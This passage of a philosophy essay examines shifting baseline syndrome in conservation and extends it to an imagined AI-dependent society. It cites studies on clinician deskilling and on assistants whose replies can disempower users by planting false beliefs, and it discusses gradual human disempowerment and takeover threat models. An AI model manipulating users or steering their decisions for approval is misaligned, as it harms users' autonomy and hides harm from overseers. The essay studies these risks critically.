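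Photographs from Key West, Florida, show the biological change directly. For decades, charter boat customers posed there beside a board displaying the day's best fish. Loren McClenachan (2009) measured the fish in pictures taken between 1956 and 2007 and estimated that their average weight fell from 19.9 to 2.3 kilograms. Large groupers filled the board in the 1950s, and small snappers filled it in 2007. The price of a trip did not fall to match. Pauly (2016) captioned a picture from the 1980s "They are still happy and proud" in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, a set of slides for a talk.

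These photographs meet Papworth's requirement of a real change, but not her requirement about perceptions, because nobody asked the anglers what they thought people used to catch. The anglers' smiles are also weak evidence that they were satisfied, since people usually smile for photographs. But customers kept paying about the same for much smaller fish, which is hard to explain if they were comparing their catch with the one from 1956.

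Samuel Turvey and colleagues (2010) interviewed people in fishing communities along the Yangtze about the baiji, a river dolphin that had probably died out by then. Younger people, especially those under about fifty, were much less likely to recognize it from a picture. Jones stresses how quickly this happened, even though these were rural communities with strong ties between generations and the baiji was a large, striking animal. Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2015) interviewed 300 adults in 13 villages in the Bolivian Amazon and found that older people recognized more of the changes that deforestation and hunting had brought. The researchers attributed much of the difference to older people not passing on what they knew.

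Papworth and her colleagues ran three studies. Two of them, with people who hunted wild animals for meat, had too little biological data to be conclusive. In the third, they asked residents of a Yorkshire village which garden birds were common now and which had been common twenty years earlier, and compared the answers with bird counts. Older and more experienced residents were better at naming the three birds that had been most common in the past. The researchers also found some personal amnesia, as people who thought nothing had changed tended to name today's common birds when they described the past.

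Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, did this on a larger scale, asking 330 people in Britain about ten bird species and comparing their answers with long-running national counts. Older people's perceptions of past conditions matched the counts significantly better than younger people's. Older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed help. Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing a difference in what people want.

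### What reviewers found when they looked

For years, people cited shifting baseline syndrome far more often than they tested for it. Jones found that even after 2009 few researchers compared perceptions directly with biological records. Some reconstructed the past from the testimony of the people whose memories they were testing, so they could not show whether those memories were accurate.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston 2024) is the first systematic review of the evidence. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of what people of different ages thought about climate, fish, wildlife, land or pollution. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures, which is 71 per cent of the total and 86 per cent of those with a clear result. Younger people held it in 9, and 13 gave no clear result. The pattern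 was strongest for fisheries and other natural resources, at 22 of 23 clear cases, and weaker for climate, at 24 of 31.

The gap between generations varied widely. In part of Alaska, the share of people who thought the water had become dirtier or scarcer was more than 70 per cent smaller in younger generations than in older ones. Elsewhere, researchers found almost no difference between young and old.

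The review has serious limits, most of which Soga and Gaston point out themselves. They counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. The studies averaged 2.0 on a five-point quality scale. About four in five of the measures concerned farmers, fishers and others who live off the land or sea. Researchers who found no age effect among fishers may never have published, which could explain some of the lopsided score for fisheries. Most of the studies lacked detailed records of past conditions, so Soga and Gaston could not work out how many older people were under a memory illusion. They doubt that many were, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating.

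Every study also questioned people of different ages at one time, rather than following the same people over time. So we cannot tell whether a community's norm has fallen or whether young people always know less about the past and catch up as they grow older, perhaps because their elders correct them or they read about it. Only a fallen norm would be a shifting baseline in Pauly's sense.

Another explanation is that older people have lived through more of the decline. A woman of seventy should report a greater loss of birds over her lifetime than a man of twenty, and neither is mistaken. Their answers are evidence of shifting baselines only if he also believes that birds were never more abundant than in his childhood.

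Not everyone shows the pattern. Jones asked managers of British nature reserves about six bird species on their land, including how many birds there were, how many there could be and how many they aimed for. The managers' answers did not differ significantly with experience, and she calculated that even a larger sample would probably reveal only small effects. *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (Lovell, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research on Curaçao and Bonaire, where fishers' baselines had not shifted because families and neighbours passed on stories of past catches. Scuba divers on the same islands, who had not heard the stories, thought the reefs were healthier than they were.

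In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) studied a new district of Harbin, China, built over farmland and fishponds. They interviewed 42 people, analysed 1,018 online survey responses and compared both with official data on green space, water quality and fish. People who had known the place for longer knew more about it, but age made no difference once the researchers took this into account. Most people judged the direction of change correctly. People who relied on state television knew less about the district's past than others.

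Together, these findings are good evidence that people who arrive later often know less about what has been lost, but weak evidence about how fast their norms fall. They also suggest that this ignorance is avoidable, since storytelling alone was enough to prevent it in Curaçao.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a marsh holds 100 breeding pairs of a wading bird. Each generation accepts losing up to 15 per cent of the birds it knew in its youth, and each loses the full 15 per cent. After *n* generations, 100 × 0.85ⁿ pairs remain. These numbers are invented, as is the last column of the table, which shows what would happen if each generation measured its 15 per cent against the number of birds its parents knew in their youth.

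| End of generation | Pairs left if people judge by their own youth | Pairs left if people judge by their parents' youth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 72 | 85 |
| 5 | 44 | 61 |
| 10 | 20 | 44 |

Suppose a marsh starts with 100 pairs of birds, and each generation accepts a loss of 15 per cent of the number it knew in its youth. After ten generations, about 20 pairs remain. The tenth generation loses only three or four pairs, which seems about as serious to them as losing fifteen did to the first. If every generation had judged by the original 100 pairs, the marsh would still have 85.

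If each generation judges by its parents' youth, the second generation notices that the first has already used the allowance. Losses then happen only in every other generation, and more than twice as many birds survive to the end. The stories on Curaçao could help the fish in the same way, at least where people act on what they know.

The model exaggerates in some ways. Drainage or hunting kills the birds, and a low baseline only removes one reason to stop it. Real people also object to some losses and repair others. The losses in Key West came much faster than in the model, since the average weight of a trophy fish fell by 88 per cent in about fifty years, well within the memory of a single angler. When a decline is that quick, a norm that falls between generations cannot be the main reason nobody stopped it.

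Each generation in the model sees 15 per cent of its birds disappear and may be sorry, so by the objection's own standard each suffers a small harm. But that standard omits the total decline from 100 pairs to 20, which nobody in the tenth generation regrets.

Suppose people did not notice losses of 1 per cent a generation. At that rate, 100 pairs of birds would fall to 20 in about 160 generations, and according to premise (3) nobody would ever have been harmed. A generation that destroyed the same birds within a few years would have harmed many people. There is some truth in this, since sudden losses disrupt lives. But the people at the end have the same 20 pairs either way, and it is hard to believe that they are any better off because the birds disappeared slowly.

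A defender can accept this and reply that people at the end of either process lost nothing, and that the sudden destruction was worse only for the people who watched it. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a government could turn a serious harm into no harm at all by destroying the same things more slowly.

### Not noticing and not minding

Soga and Gaston left out studies that asked only whether people supported action on the environment, to avoid confusing beliefs about the past with attitudes to conservation. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the best review of the evidence covers what people think used to be there, while the objection is about what they want and how they feel.

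A person can fail to notice a loss and still feel its effects. A young fisher in the Gulf of California who thinks the sea was always this empty still catches fewer fish. He may worry about being poor without connecting that worry to the loss of the grouper his grandfather caught. The loss makes him feel worse than he otherwise would, so it harms him even according to premise (3), and a hedonist would agree.

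In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues compared local weather records across the United States with more than two billion Twitter posts. When unusual temperatures came back year after year, people soon posted about them less. Moore and her colleagues estimated that people's idea of normal weather came from what they had experienced roughly two to eight years earlier.

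They also measured the mood of the posts, using software that classifies words as positive or negative. Extreme temperatures kept making people's posts more negative even after they had stopped mentioning the weather, so they seem to have still disliked temperatures they no longer found remarkable.

If this is right, we can't infer from people's silence that they have adapted in the way premise (2) requires. Someone who is irritable in the heat feels the lack of a cooler summer even if she doesn't think of it that way. But we can't extend the result to people born into a hotter country, because Moore's data covered only a few years and many of the people posting remembered earlier summers. Tweets are also only a rough guide to how people feel.

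The anglers in Key West are a harder case for the critic, because nobody goes hungry when a snapper is smaller than a grouper. If the pleasure of a fishing trip comes from being on the water and catching the biggest fish of the day, a customer in 2007 may have enjoyed himself as much as his grandfather did. In that case he lost nothing by a hedonist's standard, but he probably did lose something on an informed-desire theory, since it is hard to imagine an angler who saw both photographs and had no preference between the trips.

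Some fishers' contentment also rests on a false belief. The beginners at Arraial do Cabo wrongly believed that the shark was naturally rare, whereas Joan's ignorance involves no false belief about medicine. An informed-desire theorist therefore has a simpler case against their contentment than against Joan's. Their mistake is also easy to correct by telling them.

### Telling people what used to be there

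Learning about the past may change the minds of people who are content only because they don't know what was lost, but it should not change the minds of people whose contentment is already informed. Few researchers have tested this. Nick Hanley, Richard Ready and colleagues did so with visitors and residents in two British national parks, in *The impacts of knowledge of the past on preferences* (2008, published in a journal in 2009).

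Woodland covers about a quarter of the park in the Trossachs, in Scotland, and most of it is conifer plantation. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw a map from the 1750s showing the woods, with a description of the oak, birch, hazel and other trees that grew there. Another saw a map from the 1890s with a similar description, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. The researchers then asked everyone about possible future changes in the amount of woodland.

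The study in England's Lake District used travellers' descriptions instead of maps. Daniel Defoe, who visited in 1722, thought the hills barren, frightening and of no use to man or beast. Fifty years later, the naturalist Thomas Pennant admired the region's wooded slopes and beautiful bays. Again, a quarter of the participants read Defoe, a quarter Pennant, a quarter both and a quarter neither.

People who learned that the landscape had changed, or that opinions of it had changed, were more likely to favour changing it again. Because the researchers assigned the information, they can conclude that it caused the difference, whereas a survey can show only that people who know more about the past also want something different.

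This supports the critic up to a point. At least some people's preference for the present landscape depended on not having thought about any other, and a single map or paragraph of prose was enough to weaken it. Some of their attachment was probably what Bostrom and Ord called status quo bias.

But although the information made people less attached to the present, those who favoured change did not necessarily want the woods of the 1750s back. The Lake District readings make this especially clear, because neither described an option that had been lost. Defoe's might even have put people off wild hills. Readers learned that other people had looked at these hills differently, and this seems to have been enough to make them less sure that the present landscape was the right one. A defender of adaptation could fairly say that new information had produced new preferences, and ask why we should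 trust those more than the old ones.

Part of the answer is that people who know more have taken more into account, though this does not hold for every piece of information. People's preferences would also have moved if the researchers had shown them only photographs of landslides. A better experiment would give people a balanced account of what they had gained and lost, ask what they wanted, and ask again a year later. Soga and Gaston, drawing on research into environmental education, warn that the effects of information are often limited and short-lived. If people's old preferences returned within months, we would have to decide whether they had forgotten what they learned or had considered it and gone back to what they liked.

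Looking at a map also gives someone very little knowledge of a wood. Someone who reads about the oaks and still prefers the conifers is better informed than she was, but less well informed than someone who has walked through both. This limits what we could learn by describing the practice of medicine to Joan.

The study also shows a difficulty with the word "baseline". Farmers and woodcutters had already shaped Defoe's Lake District and the Trossachs of the 1750s, where the plantations described at the time included spruce, walnut and laburnum. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* notes that coral reefs have changed throughout their history, with or without people, so choosing a baseline means choosing a normal or desirable state. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, the writer George Monbiot complains that conservation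 in Britain protects hills that sheep have stripped of birds and insects. He is right that sheep did much of this, but many people love the bare hills, and we cannot decide from history alone whether they should.

The fact that the present generation has less than an earlier one does not by itself show that it falls short. A critic also has to explain why what the earlier generation had was worth having, using Nussbaum's list, Raz's capacities or some other standard. Environmental history shows which options people have closed off and how many of their successors know about them.

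### What people ask for

People who are unaware of an environmental loss seem willing to pay less for conservation. McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018), in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, asked 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, how the island's coral reefs had changed over the past ten years, then had them choose between hypothetical plans for protected areas with different results and costs. The researchers used these choices to estimate what people would pay each year for a plan that increased coral and recreational catches by 30 per cent and cut coastal development by 30 per cent. People who had perceived a decline in the reefs would pay about $257, compared with about $103 for the others.

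Nobody in this survey received any information about the past, so we cannot tell whether remembering a richer reef made people willing to pay more. People who care about reefs may both look at them more closely and be willing to pay more. McClenachan and her colleagues suggest that the result may also arise because people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Someone who remembers a richer reef would see the protected area as a way to recover a loss, while someone who does not would see it as an optional extra.

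If that is right, the two groups describe the same reef differently, and it is not obvious whose willingness to pay we should use. An economist who takes people's actual preferences at face value would conclude that protection is worth less where people have forgotten more. The value of protecting a reef would then fall as the damage aged, even if the reef could recover just as well. This is the tie between contented futures again, but here it could affect a budget decision.

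A norm can also shift toward more nature, which may lead people to resist restoration. Soga and Gaston describe the pine forests of northern Arizona, which have grown much denser over the past century because people put out the fires that used to thin them. Rural residents, who lived closest to the forest, were less likely than others to support managers' plans to cut some of the trees and burn the undergrowth. The researchers who surveyed them suggested that the residents were used to dense forest and found it hard to see a thinned one as healthy.

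Officials may also treat a recent, depleted state as normal when they set targets. The Dogger Bank is a large shallow area of the North Sea where people have fished for centuries. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* reports that in 2012 a British conservation agency set objectives for restoring it using data from the previous ten years, although historical records showed two centuries of decline. The agency may have known about the earlier decline and used recent data because they are usually better, or because a modest target is easier to meet. The targets set by Jones's reserve managers did not depend on their experience, which is another reason not to assume that every low target comes from a shifted baseline.

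### When things get better

If people get used to losses, they should get used to recoveries too. When landowners in one part of rural Scotland wanted to turn moorland back into woodland, local people passionately opposed it. A generation later, local people stopped the same trees from being felled. Isabella Tree and her husband let farmland grow wild on their estate at Knepp, in southern England. In her book *Wilding* (2018), she wrote that their oldest neighbours tended to welcome the scrubby landscape, which resembled the one they had known as children. Younger neighbours, who had grown up with tidy fields, were more critical.

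These cases pose problems for both sides. The defender can point out that people came to like the Scottish woodland just as they had come to like the moorland, so their approval of the woodland proves no more than their approval of the moorland did. The critic can reply that the older neighbours at Knepp were the only people there who had known both landscapes, and that they liked the wilder one. But they had grown up with the wilder one, and may have preferred it for that reason.

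People also believe in recoveries that have not happened. Lovell and her colleagues found that some people thought certain species were increasing after a new conservation law came into force, though there was no biological evidence of this. They called this a policy placebo effect. These people no longer felt a loss that was still there, so premise (3) implies that the law benefited them even if it saved no animals.

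According to official figures, the river in Harbin had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after the city had cleaned up the water and restocked it. Most of the people Gao and his colleagues surveyed knew that things had improved. Some who had been there before the recovery began reported only the improvement and not the earlier decline, which the researchers classed as personal amnesia. A 28-year-old bank clerk repeated a claim from television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century.

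If the decline is left out, 64 species look like a success, and nobody asks about the other fifteen. The people who had known the old town best were not much help either, because those who had lived there or visited often knew significantly less than others about the natural surroundings of the new one. Their farms, factories and friends had gone, and an 88-year-old retired engineer who had worked at the pumping plant told the interviewer he saw no reason to go back.

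## How an AI-dependent world could close options that nobody later misses

Nobody has yet grown up in the delegating society, so we cannot compare its people's memories with old records, as researchers did for fish and birds. Clinics have used AI systems for only a few years, so the doctors who work with them now, like Joan's great-grandmother, knew the work before the systems arrived. Studies of these doctors can show whether the early steps towards such a society are under way, but not how people born later would feel about it.

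The invented case assumes that the systems do at least as well as people ever did. Medicine gives this some support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies of doctors who work with AI. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and did 44 per cent less reading. Another trial gave doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. This last result is limited evidence for replacing doctors, because it comes from a single trial that used written cases rather than patients.

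The case also assumes that the systems do not break down, which is harder to accept. When researchers independently tested a system that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. In a country where nobody could diagnose unaided, a system could get worse for years without anyone being able to tell, and patients would blame the disease. They would be harmed even by premise (3) without missing human doctors, like the young fisher who does not connect his poverty with the missing grouper.

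### Skills that people lose

The best-known evidence that doctors get worse without AI after getting used to it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. It covered four Polish centres that began using such systems routinely in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*).

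Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, some before AI systems arrived and some in the months afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, the margin of error for this fall is between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who guessed that doctors had come to rely on the systems too much. His surprise suggests that the doctors had probably not noticed themselves getting worse.

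A comparison of the same clinics at two times cannot show that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. For example, the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed, although the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

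*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested for the same effect and did not find it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining, of at least 5 millimetres. Seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more.

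| Doctors, and what they found | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors hardly changed, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues estimate that these doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.76 to 1.12 times their earlier odds, while the Polish range for adenomas is 0.53 to 0.89. An 11% to 24% drop in the odds would fit both ranges.

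The studies may be measuring a change in habit more than a loss of skill. A doctor used to waiting for the system to mark a spot might look less carefully on a day without it, but recover within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that AI might have a "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not show how large such effects are or how long they last.

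### Skills that people never acquire

Joan never had a skill to lose, so the less experienced Norwegian doctors resemble her a little more. They found more polyps while the system was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after they removed the system, but none of it remained once they adjusted for differences between patients. The doctors had not learned to find the extra polyps alone. The researchers also found no sign that using the system had made the doctors worse, though three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

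Each doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the system only flagged spots on the image while the doctor steered the camera and decided what to remove. To learn about someone like Joan, we would need to study doctors who had worked with a system from their first day, or who only passed on a diagnosis the system had made.

People may also fail to learn a skill because nobody needs them to. If radiologists do 44 per cent less reading, a hospital can manage with fewer of them and train fewer. Each hospital that does this acts sensibly, and its patients do better. Hospitals could equally use the time saved to see more patients, so this is only a possibility. But a country could become the delegating society this way without anyone choosing it and without any doctor becoming less skilled.

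### Decisions that people no longer make

A person can keep all her skills but stop using them to make decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when the paper appeared. Software described and grouped the conversations to protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really hers, or act against her values. They call this situational disempowerment.

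The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Risks were more frequent when people asked about relationships or health. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages across fifty or more exchanges, apparently sent them as written, and came straight back to ask what to say next. A few regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. They mostly measured potential harm, because transcripts seldom show what users did afterwards.

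Sharma and colleagues' definition does not detect what has happened to Joan. It compares a person's beliefs with the facts, and her judgements and actions with her own values, so even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. They add that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as with people who can no longer steer by the stars but have satellite navigation. Joan knows that doctors once existed, her tastes are her own and she acts on them. If researchers applied this measure to the delegating society every year, they could find no change even after the last medical school closed.

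Someone who lets Claude write her love letters can go back to writing them herself, but if a system refuses her benefit claim and no official can overrule it, she cannot take over the decision. When an institution takes a decision away from people, they lose the option of making it and the option of arguing with whoever does. Joan's cousin has lost both options where laws are concerned. A study of how people use their own assistants would miss this loss, because he never asked for it.

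### Variety in ideas and ways of life

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture matters more than any single decision because it shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. If AI systems come to select most of what people read and watch, those systems will influence these values too. The paper claims that social media feeds have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, as support. Even if the claim is right, the feeds may be pushing people's views further apart, which is hardly a loss of variety.

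Even good advice could reduce variety. A town of 100 people might have twenty clubs of five members each. If everyone asks the same AI system how to spend Saturdays, and it recommends the three pastimes that most people enjoy, average enjoyment might rise from 6 to 7 out of 10. Everyone gains by taking the advice, and the other seventeen clubs close, which nobody intended. A girl born later who would have loved bell-ringing never hears of it.

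A system that knew each person well might notice the girl's ear for rhythm, tell her about bell-ringing and find four others who would like it. The same technology would then keep alive a pastime that the town might otherwise have lost. So AI advice could preserve or close such options, depending on whether it follows what has been popular or what suits the person asking.

### What AI opens

A defender of AI can fairly point out that it also opens options. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system examined 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist's help. It caught 87.2 per cent of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. In a town with no eye doctor, such a system gives people an option they never had. An AI tutor could teach a child in a language that has no printed textbooks, and translation could let her read anything without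 giving up that language. If GPT-4's score on written cases carried over to real patients, anyone with a telephone could get medical advice that once required a good clinic.

The delegating society should also have given Joan a new way to learn medicine. Its systems teach every class and have more medical information than any doctor had. They could teach her to diagnose, invent patients for her to practise on and correct her mistakes. She would lack a teacher, as we supposed, only if nobody had asked the systems to teach medicine or someone had forbidden it.

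Even the best tutor could not give Joan a patient who needed her. With a system next door that is at least as good, her judgement would affect nobody's health, and she would practise medicine much as Clark's would-be samurai practises with a sword. A defender can say that this is enough for the few who want it. A critic who thinks medicine is valuable because other people depend on the doctor will say that the option closed when they stopped depending on her.

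### Influence that shrinks without a takeover

In the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize it. They reasoned that institutions stay responsive to people because they need people. Firms need workers, governments need people who work and pay taxes, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI becomes the cheaper or better alternative in these roles, institutions that rely on people fall behind those that do not. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version, lists economic labour, decision making, artistic creation and companionship among the roles AI could take over.

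A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to give them a say. If it can also use AI to influence what they believe, they will find it harder to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think each loss would make the next one easier, and that the result could be global and permanent even if every AI system did what its designers intended. The process might even end in human extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that the economy could put to other uses.

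People would certainly mind that ending, so it does not test the objection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a version that does, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Parliaments and votes could continue but no longer have any effect. The paper counts this loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, and it grants that deciding which kinds of influence matter requires value judgements.

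Some critics doubt that people would lose so much. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the question of whether AI systems would gain power from whether people would then be disempowered. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives an economic reason to doubt that they would be. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. On this view, a few people might become far too powerful, but people as a whole would stay rich and so probably keep control of their culture.

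This may reassure us about humanity without helping Joan's cousin, unless he is one of the owners. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* concludes that giving everybody a loyal AI to look after their interests would help at the margin but would not solve the problem. One reader objected that such representatives might do more, because better technology could let people leave a society that disempowered them, even for colonies in space.

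In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects as a sociologist that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes things worse, as if nobody would object. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight, and he expects serious conflict long before any quiet ending. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

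This is a good objection to a forecast about the people who live through the change, but it is weaker for later generations, because people resist what they mind and, under premise (2), later generations will not mind. Joan's great-grandmother might have marched to keep the clinics human, but if she lost, Joan would have no reason to march. So Jedlička and a defender of adaptation cannot both be right about the same generation, and a quiet ending requires only that the defender be right about later generations.

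A defender of a comfortable society whose members have no influence would probably say that most people have almost none now and are not troubled by it, since one vote in forty million changes nothing. A critic can answer that forty million votes together still change governments, and that people's comfort depends partly on this.

### How this differs from losing trees

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their definition with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure her into the view that jobs always outweigh trees, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her opinion. People may get used to a plastic tree, but it cannot do any of this, and it does not adjust itself to make them like it.

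AI assistants adjust to users' preferences because companies train them partly on what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a model that companies might use to score an assistant's replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

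Elster warned that the fact that a preference is convenient for someone does not explain how people came to have it. Here a critic can at least name a process to investigate, and nobody need have planned it. Users reward replies that decide for them, training makes such replies more common, and people who get used to them may come to want them. If that happened, the system would help produce the contentment that researchers measure. Joan's high rating of her life would then be weak evidence that her life is good, particularly if the firm that runs the diagnostic systems also runs the schools where children learn what to expect from medicine.

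The defender can reply that parents, priests and shopkeepers have always shaped what people want and have often gained by it. The high ratings may also show, as Sharma and colleagues allow, that many people like to defer. And if a firm manipulates its users, a government can forbid that without reopening a medical school. Colburn's test for hidden influence supports the defender up to a point, since a user who learns how companies train assistants can usually go on liking her own. But someone who holds premise (3) cannot say that the firm harmed its users, because it left them with no unsatisfied wants and no bad feelings. Anyone who wants to forbid the manipulation for the users' sake needs a reason that the objection does not supply.

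As Clark's argument implied, a lost skill is easier to revive than an extinct species, especially if machines can teach it. But people need skills of judgement to notice that they have lost them and to recover them. If the delegating society decided to reopen its law schools, it would need a law to do so, and only the system that the schools were meant to replace could draft it.

A defender will say that the system would draft it faithfully, since it does everything at least as well as people did. If so, no option has closed, and each generation stays in the narrow world because it likes it there. This is true of the society we described. In a real one, people would have to trust the draft without being able to check it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that people keep a realistic means of restoring their influence, and whether they had one would depend on whether the system helped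 them.

### The whispering earring

Scott Alexander's 2012 short story *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, known to readers as "The Whispering Earring", describes an earring that advises its wearer. When someone first puts it on, it tells her that she would be better off without it. If she keeps it on, it never mentions this again and advises her on everything else, starting with careers, moving on to breakfast, and ending with how far to contract each muscle. Its advice is always better than what she would have thought of and aims at what will make her happiest. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it, and most became rich and much-loved members of their communities. When priests prepared the bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, had wasted away.

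By the standard of premise (3), following the earring harms nobody. One reader commented on the story that this seemed fine, because somebody was living a good life and it hardly mattered who. Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals and live a better version of her life. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* defends the earring, arguing that it pursues the wearer's own goals and that anything able to reproduce a person's memories, values and behaviour is that person in most of the ways that matter. But the earring is not a copy of the wearer, because it avoids mistakes the wearer would make.

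The story is less of a problem for hedonists than it looks. The earring is always right about what will make a wearer happiest, and its first advice is to take it off. So the wearers would have been happier without it, although they never regretted its advice, and a hedonist can condemn it for that reason alone. To test whether thinking for oneself matters apart from happiness, we have to imagine an earring that doesn't give that first advice because its wearers really are happiest with it on. That earring is harder to condemn, though many people would still refuse to wear it.

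A defender can also attribute our horror to the shrunken brains. Another reader thought this detail made the earring too easy to reject, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. To someone wearing them, salad tastes amazing, a dishonest salesman looks dishonest, and a person who would make a good partner looks more beautiful than anyone else. A knob sets the strength of the effect. The wearer makes every choice herself, but the glasses make the good ones attractive to her.

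If she turns the knob knowing what it does, this is close to what Elster called character planning, and he would have had little against it. But a firm might set the knob, or parents might fit the glasses at birth. The child would then never know how salad tasted without them, and whatever she examined would look right to her. She is closer to Joan's position than the earring wearers are, because she never had an earlier self who chose differently.

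Defenders can say that Joan is unlike the earring's wearers because she thinks for herself about everything except the work her society has stopped doing. One can therefore find the earring appalling and still think her life is perfectly good. That is fair if the delegation stops somewhere. The wearers gave up control of their muscles without planning to, because every earlier piece of advice had been good. The colonoscopy studies are a small real-world test of what happens when people stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors did about as well without it as they had before, and the Polish doctors seem to have done worse after months of using it for one narrow task.

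### A dystopia that its inhabitants want

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes one kind of existential catastrophe as an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". According to an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he classifies such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, such as the regime in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and most inhabitants of a desired dystopia want it.

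Anyone who accepts premise (3) has to ask what is terrible about such a place. If the majority is content while a minority suffers, the defender can also condemn it. If people like it because they believe something false, that would trouble an informed-desire theorist. If everyone is content and well informed, the world may still be much poorer than what people could have made. Ord describes existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Premise (5) sets aside impersonal reasons of this kind, so a defender can grant that humanity has lost its potential and deny that any of the inhabitants are worse off.

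The delegating society fits the idea of lock-in better than that of a world with "little or no value", since its people are healthy and some of them play the cello very well. An enforced dystopia needs guards, who may change sides, but in a desired one hardly anybody has a motive to change anything, so a mistake could last indefinitely. A good society would last for the same reason, so a critic again needs a standard that does not depend on what the inhabitants want, such as Nussbaum's list or an adequate range of options.

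The article on the EA Forum also quotes a description of a society that is more advanced than any today but contains no being whose welfare matters. Its machines might run everything smoothly with nobody there to enjoy it. By the objection's standard, this society harms nobody, because it has no people. Most defenders of the objection would surely still think it a disaster, so they must appeal to impersonal reasons, and a critic can ask why those reasons don't also count against a world that merely has fewer options. Defenders can answer that losing a few professions, as Joan's world does, is much less serious than losing everything.
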